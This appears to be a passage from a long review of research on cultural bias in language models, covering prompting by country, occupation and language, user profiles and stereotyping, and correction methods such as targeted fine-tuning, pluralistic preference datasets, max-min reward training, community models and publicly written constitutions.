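| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompt was better for four of the five models, though it still failed for some countries. The search needed a capable model to propose the instructions. When a very small model proposed them, the results for Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS 20B were worse than with the hand-written prompt.

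The main weakness is that the researchers held back some countries for the test but used the same ten questions to find the instruction and to test it. The instruction may therefore reduce bias less on other survey questions or in ordinary conversations.

People often give a model a job instead of a nationality. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) tested 234 occupations on the same five models. The answers mostly stayed on the self-expression side of the map, with many close to Protestant Europe. Within that area, risk analysts and auditors gave more secular answers, pastors gave more traditional ones, and police officers were nearer the centre. The study did not survey real auditors or pastors, so it shows what models associate with these jobs, not whether those associations are accurate. A team that tells its assistant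 to act as an auditor may unintentionally change the assistant's values slightly.

### Writing in another language

Users might hope that an assistant fluent in their language will also reflect local values. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. They asked models, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying random people about topics such as work, family and religion. GPT-3.5 labelled each imagined reply as for or against, which gave a level of support for every topic. The researchers then measured closeness as the rank correlation between these levels and those in real surveys, and fitted a regression of this form:

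closeness = model's baseline + a × consistency + b × language skill

Language skill is the model's average score on tests in that language, and consistency is how similar its answers are when the researchers repeat a question. The value of b can differ between languages and model families. If better language skills reliably brought cultural fit, b would be positive for all of them.

This was true only of Google's Gemma models. For OpenAI's models, b was positive in English (0.11), negative in Dutch (−0.19) and not statistically significant in Danish or Portuguese. Each of these values rests on only three models. The published version of *Multilingual != Multicultural* adds a third family, OLMo, whose results were also inconsistent.

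Consistency was a better predictor (a = 0.62), partly because answers that vary at random cannot match any country well. The highest closeness scores were only about 0.4. When the prompts were in Dutch, five of the six models in the first version were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion. Three of the six were closer to American opinion in Danish, and none were in Portuguese.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared the effect of prompt language with that of naming a country. They asked ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey in 11 languages. Naming the country brought the models' answers closer to people's than using the local language did, and doing both was no better than naming the country in English. Whatever the prompt, the models remained biased toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United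 States and Japan.

The preprint *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) gives results for Hofstede's dimensions. The table covers four of the six and shows how strongly the models' scores correlated with real scores across countries, averaged over the ten models.

| Dimension | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
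| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Achievement and success | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

With only 11 countries, each correlation is uncertain, but the order is the same in every row.

Even with the better prompts, the models' answers varied much less between countries than people's real answers did. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the standard deviation of countries' real averages was 0.59 times their mean. For the models' answers, the ratio was 0.10 when only the language changed and 0.29 when an English prompt named the country.

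*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* found a similar pattern for China. Compared with English prompts that didn't name China, prompting in Chinese reduced the six models' total distance from Chinese values by 15%, naming China in English reduced it by 30%, and doing both reduced it by 22%. GPT-4.1 came close to Chinese values when prompted in Chinese alone, but GPT-5 and the two DeepSeek models did not with any of the prompts.

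The models' difficulty may be less a lack of cultural knowledge than a failure to use it when it is relevant. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave much better localised answers when the prompt stated the cultural context. The language of a prompt seems to be a weaker signal.

The language of a prompt can change a model's advice in ways that users do not expect. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged a friend's depression more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same information in English instead of Chinese. A bilingual user could therefore get different advice about the same friend by switching languages.

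### Profiles, memory and stereotypes

An assistant can also store information about its user, either as a short profile or as a record of past conversations. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both on seven models, using the real survey answers of 1,000 people. The profiles listed details such as age, education, occupation and continent. The conversations were simulated chats about careers or investments, in which another model played the user.

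Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's answers to 55 questions and the person's own. They also counted how often the model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. Replacing someone's answers with those of a random member of the same group gives a rate of about 50%. The table shows results for four of the models, averaged over the two kinds of chat.

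| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, chats | Closer to group, profile | Closer to group, chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |

Profiles improved accuracy for five of the seven models but also pulled their answers toward group averages, which the researchers call stereotyping. Some of this is unavoidable, because when a model knows only someone's demographics, its best guess will usually be near the group's typical answer. Even a very accurate model would therefore have a high stereotyping rate. Stereotyping disadvantages people who disagree with their group, because the profile gives the model no way to identify them.

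Zhong and colleagues recommend that assistants build a history of individual interactions instead of storing demographic labels. The chats moved answers away from group averages, but that doesn't show that the models understood the individual. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were less accurate with the chats than with no information at all, perhaps because it is hard to infer someone's views on religion or family from a discussion of investments. Answers were also further from group averages in a check with 80 real conversations, but the check did not measure accuracy.

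These profiles did not include names or nationalities, which carry a further risk because people may reveal them for other reasons. An assistant in a work chat, for example, usually sees everyone's name. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) cites research showing that names affect models' job recommendations and cultural assumptions. Naming a nationality can also produce caricature. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's tests, Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields, and Llama began some of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

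A specific preference the user has chosen to share, such as not drinking alcohol, is safer than a label such as "Muslim", which leaves the assistant to guess the user's preferences.

### Using these methods in a group

The cultural prompts in these studies each name one country, but colleagues who share a model may come from several. Suppose a Finn and a Jordanian share GPT-4o and each holds their country's average values. By Tao and colleagues' measurements, the model's answers without a cultural prompt are 0.20 units from the Finn's values and 4.10 from the Jordanian's. A prompt naming Jordan reduces the Jordanian's distance to 0.36. But Finland and Jordan are at least 3.9 units apart, so the answers are now at least 3.5 units from the Finn's values, and the poor fit has moved from one colleague to the other. An answer halfway between the two countries would be about two units from each.

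For personal advice, the assistant could avoid this problem by answering each person separately. A joint email or a restaurant booking needs one answer, so telling the assistant to ask every member before it recommends anything may help more than a prompt about culture. Switching languages rarely helps a group whose only common language is English.

Some tools don't let users edit the prompt. The autocomplete tool in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment adapted to Indian writers only after they had put some Indian context into their text. People who reply to a public consultation cannot instruct the system that sorts their replies.

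Where users can change the prompt, the people whom the default suits least have to do most of the work. With the optimised prompts, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 units closer to the United States. An American therefore loses very little by keeping the default, while a Jordanian colleague has to notice the problem, find a prompt that works and perhaps persuade others who were happy with the assistant already.

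A profile for each member could reduce this work, since nobody would have to repeat their needs in every conversation. The assistant would still have to weigh the profiles against one another, protect private details and record people's wishes correctly. If members could write and correct their own entries, they would at least be able to see the mistakes that affect them.

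## Correcting the bias with training data, several models and public input

Prompts and profiles leave the model itself unchanged. Developers could also change the model by training it on other data, giving minority raters more weight, combining it with other models, or asking the public how it should behave. Most of these methods cost more than a prompt, and a change to a shared model affects everyone who uses it, including people the old default suited.

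### Training on the worst-matched groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried to improve models for the people they matched worst. The method has five steps:

1. Describe 63 kinds of people by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. Ask the model 100 times how important God is in the life of each kind of person, on a scale from 1 to 10.
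2. Compare the answers with those of real people in the World Values Survey, using the Wasserstein distance. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.
3. Pick the five profiles with the worst match.
4. Train the model on the most common answers that these five kinds of people gave to other survey questions, none of them about religion.
5. Ask the question about God again for all 63 profiles.

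The training used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights to a model without changing the original ones. For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, it took 1,180 examples and less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Bielik's five worst matches were all American. The table shows Bielik's average distance from each set of profiles, calculated from the study's averages and reported changes.

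| Profiles | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five American targets | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Other Americans | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Slovaks | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| All 63 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The distance from the five targets fell by 16.8%, but the average over all 63 profiles rose slightly. After training, Bielik's five worst matches were all Chinese people aged 50 or over, and the largest distance among the five rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

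Czolgowski and Iyasele argue that Bielik learned how these Americans answer surveys in general, because the training included no questions about religion. But they also found that its answers had shifted toward higher numbers for all three countries. This made the answers more accurate for Americans and Slovaks, many of whom are religious, and less accurate for Chinese people, 52% of whom chose 1. If Bielik had learned something specific to Americans, its answers for Chinese profiles should have changed little.

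The method failed with Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model whose worst matches were all Chinese. Training increased its distance from them by 13.9% on average. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model may have been too small to benefit, or that its earlier preference tuning was too strong to overcome.

The results come from one survey question, so they don't show whether the training affected the models' advice, general ability or safety. They do show a risk for mixed groups. If an American and a Chinese colleague shared the retrained Bielik, the training would have moved part of the poor fit from one to the other, as the prompt that named Jordan did.

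### CultureLLM and tests beyond surveys

An earlier project, *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), used survey answers to teach models about whole cultures. The researchers chose 50 questions from the World Values Survey and treated each culture's typical answer as the correct one. GPT-4 reworded the questions to produce more examples, and a filter removed versions that strayed too far from the original meaning. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the results, making one model for each of nine cultures, for about $6 each, and a single model for all nine.

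The filter let some odd versions through. The survey asks whether people want to make their parents proud, but one version asks whether they want to "bring vanity to my parents". The cultural categories were also broad. "Arabic culture", for example, was an average of Jordan and Iraq.

Li and colleagues went beyond surveys by testing the models on recognising offensive language, hate speech and similar content in 59 collections of text, a task that depends partly on local norms. CultureLLM scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on average, and the researchers found no loss of ability in tests of reasoning and mathematics.

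*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the approach with small open-weight models and had less success. Training on survey data raised an untuned Llama model's average offensive-language score from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100, but lowered the tuned version's score from 30.0 to 28.0. Both versions gave fewer unusable replies after training, so part of the benefit probably came from learning to answer in the required format.

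The researchers also checked whether training on a culture helped most with texts from that culture. They divided the score of each culture's own model by the best score any of the ten models got on the same texts, then averaged the results. If the Korean model scored 30 on Korean texts and the best model scored 40, Korea's result would be 0.75. An average of 1 would mean that every culture's own model scored highest on its texts. The tuned Llama averaged only 0.76.

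Adding written examples of everyday norms to the survey data raised this average to 0.89 for Llama and increased it slightly for Gemma and Qwen. When Wikipedia articles about each culture were added as well, all three models did no better than with survey data alone, or did worse. Models may therefore need examples of how people behave in particular situations, but adding more cultural text does not always help.

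Training sometimes lowered scores for general knowledge. The tuned Llama scored 45.4 on a broad knowledge test before survey training and 42.8 on average afterwards. Adding the examples of norms to the survey data raised the score to 50.4, but training on those examples alone lowered it to 19.6. The researchers think this drop reflects a reduced ability to follow instructions more than forgotten facts.

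A separate model for each culture could suit people who work alone, but in a group chat with Korean and German members, someone would have to decide which model should answer.

### Asking a wider range of people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records which chatbot replies people prefer. Surveys about subjects such as God or divorce don't measure this. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. The samples from Britain and the United States roughly matched each country's census, and the samples from elsewhere were smaller. Participants chose their own subjects, and the researchers encouraged them to raise personal values and controversial issues. They rated up to four replies to each opening message. They earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, or roughly £16,000 in total.

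Most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed about how important it was for a model to be aligned with their values, giving this an average rating of 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26. Their preferences among models also varied by region. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

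Kirk and colleagues used the American ratings to simulate what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. Compared with the model a representative panel chose, the model chosen by a panel of 100 white people tended to get higher ratings from the whole population but lower ratings from people who were not white. A developer who looked only at the overall average would miss the lower ratings from minorities.

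The American data also suggest that no single model can please everyone. Even the most popular model was ranked first by only 45% of the people who saw its reply alongside the others. A group that shares an assistant will probably include someone who would have preferred a different one.

PRISM has its own gaps. All the participants spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

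Recruiting more varied raters helps little if the replies they compare all express the same values, as Bhatia and colleagues found in standard datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, the raters' choices cannot show this difference.

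Researchers surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose among replies to everyday requests. The replies were written to reflect traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The replies of 21 models varied much less, and in English they covered the preferences of only 41% of participants. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional replies.

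Zhang and colleagues found a simple way to make the candidates more varied. They asked one model to write four replies together that represented different values, instead of generating each reply separately. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%.

They then trained Llama models to favour each kind of value in turn. Fine-tuning barely changed the Llama models when the candidate replies came from separate requests, even when 21 models supplied them. After fine-tuning on the varied sets, the models' replies reflected the intended value better than the original models' replies in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so people might not notice the same improvement.

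The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, so the dataset cost much more per person than PRISM. Community Alignment includes nobody from Africa or the Middle East, so it cannot directly show what people in Jordan or Nigeria prefer.

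### Training for the worst-off group of raters

Better data can record a minority's preferences, but standard preference tuning may still erase them, as the earlier calculation with a 70/30 split showed. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) changes what the model learns to maximise. It gives each group of raters its own reward model and looks for the language model π that makes this expression as large as possible:

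min{R₁(π), R₂(π), …, Rₖ(π)} − β × D(π)

R₁(π) is the average score that the first group's reward model gives to π's answers, and k is the number of groups. The last term is the same penalty as in standard preference tuning. The method applies the max-min rule from the restaurant example to groups of raters instead of five colleagues.

The developer does not have to ask raters about their culture. An algorithm can find groups from their choices:

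1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

During training, the method repeatedly checks which group has the lowest score and adjusts the language model to suit that group. Czolgowski and Iyasele chose their targets only once. A method that kept checking could have switched its target to the older Chinese profiles when their match became the worst.

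Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups that wanted different kinds of answers. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, ten A raters for each B rater | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Standard, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
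| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Max-min helped the minority by about 12 points compared with standard training on the ten-to-one mixture, without hurting the majority. But the researchers describe finding the groups in an equal mixture, so the second row is probably the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the minority gained only about 4 points, and each test used only 50 prompts.

The algorithm sorted all the simulated raters correctly, but real people may not fall into two distinct groups. If a developer looks for too few groups, the algorithm could merge a small community into a larger one, and the small community would lose its protection. The method can't protect people who are missing from the ratings. *MPO* (2025) warns that training several reward models, as this method does, takes a lot of computing power, and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable. It proposes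 an alternative that needs less computing power.

Other reward models preserve disagreement between raters in different ways. A distributional model predicts how widely people's ratings of an answer will vary, and a personalised one predicts how a particular person will rate it. Community Alignment could support research on both, because it has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts and a median of 26 conversations per rater.

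A personalised reward model could help a shared assistant estimate how much each colleague would like a restaurant, but the assistant would still need a rule for combining those estimates into one choice. Max-min training does not provide that rule, because it protects the worst-off group of raters across all the training prompts, not the worst-off person in a particular conversation.

### Regional models and combinations of models

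A country or community could also build its own model. Li and colleagues considered this too expensive for ordinary researchers because it requires a lot of text and computing power. The results so far give little reason to expect a regional model to match its home population. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three models before any extra training. They used Slovakia in place of Poland because the survey had no recent Polish data. The table shows the average distances for the question about God.

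| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bielik (Polish) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 (American) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-4B (Chinese) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

No model was closest to its home population, and the Chinese model was furthest from China. However, one question is a weak test of a regional model, and some of the figures are doubtful. The researchers report that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every profile, while the average Chinese answer is 2.8. A model that always answered 7 would have a distance of at least 0.47 from China, not the reported 0.20.

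A regional model might still know more about local law, food or manners, which this comparison did not test. But switching a culturally mixed group to one member's regional model would only replace one cultural default with another.

Combining models could avoid that choice. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) adds several small "community models" to one large model. The researchers trained each small model on text from a particular community and had it comment on the user's question. The large model then uses the comments in one of three ways, which correspond to the three kinds of pluralism described earlier:

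- It summarises all the comments in one answer.
- It picks the comment that best fits a perspective the user has named, and bases its answer on that.
- It produces a separate set of answer probabilities from each comment, then averages them, usually giving larger communities more weight.

The summaries covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. The gains in steering were smaller. When told to answer as a member of an American demographic group, ChatGPT gave the group's most common answer 56.4% of the time with the community models and 53.1% without them.

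The researchers went beyond surveys and asked people which of two written answers better reflected diverse values, but they didn't ask which was more useful. The six communities in the main experiments were left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources of news and social media, so the results are stronger evidence about political variety than about cultural variety.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for such systems in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*. They argue that the teams behind leading models are too alike to represent everyone, and that companies have little commercial reason to serve small communities. With a modular system, a community could contribute its own model without waiting for a company to retrain the main one. However, running several models makes answers slower and more expensive, and mistakes can pass from one model to another.

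A community model could help a mixed team notice a concern that nobody had mentioned, such as a religious objection to a wine bar. But its output would represent a community's views, which a colleague from that community may not share. Weighting the models' answers by community size would also leave a small minority with little influence on the final answer.

### Public input on a model's rules

Collective Constitutional AI lets the public help write a model's rules. It builds on Constitutional AI, in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and trains the model to follow them. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. On the online platform Polis, participants cast 38,252 votes on proposed principles and contributed 1,127 statements of their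 own.

An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one with nearly two-thirds of them and one with the rest. The researchers then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

consensus score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a principle. Its score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67, although about 86% of all participants support it. A second principle, supported by 86% of each group, has the same overall support but a score of 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The researchers' cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second principle would enter the constitution.

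*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because the smaller group can block a principle, but it cannot add one that only its own members want. The rule also protects groups of people who vote similarly, not cultural communities. If 20 people from one community were in the larger group and all rejected a principle, the larger group's agreement would fall by only about 3 percentage points.

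Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one. The public's model showed less social bias in nine areas and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively rather than refuse to answer. None of these results shows that the public's model was closer to the values of less represented cultures, and all the participants were American.

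Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) later noted that nobody had tested whether such models follow specific principles in their constitutions.

The researchers made many of the decisions themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, removed unsuitable proposals, merged similar ones and set the cut-off so that the number of ideas matched Anthropic's constitution. They explained these choices openly, but participants had no vote on them or on whether Anthropic would use the result in its products.

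OpenAI has also paid for experiments with public input through a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reports that the projects used votes, interviews and online discussions to collect people's views. Many of the projects had no clear plan for how the results would affect a model.

### Participation closer to the application

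Suresh and colleagues argue that public input into a foundation model has a "participatory ceiling". Developers intend the model for almost any use, so they can't identify everyone it will affect or discuss every situation where it might cause harm. Participants can comment on general principles, but the company still decides whether to build the model, what data to use and where to sell it.

They propose giving people more control at two levels above the foundation model:

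- **The "subfloor"** covers a field such as reproductive health. Patients, clinicians and others affected would develop shared data, standards and rules that many applications could use.
- **The "surface"** is a particular application, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility. The people who will use it, or whom it will affect, would help decide what it should do and whether to build it at all.

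The proposal illustrates these levels with cases from medicine, finance and journalism, but it does not test whether they make AI systems fairer. Applications would also inherit biases from the foundation model, and local groups may lack the money or technical skill to remove them.

Even so, this approach fits a shared assistant better than a national vote does. A company's staff could decide whether the assistant in their work chat should correct people publicly, whose holidays it should consider when scheduling meetings, and when it should ask everyone before acting. Staff from a small minority could still lose those votes, so they would need a way to challenge a rule that burdens them more than it burdens their colleagues.
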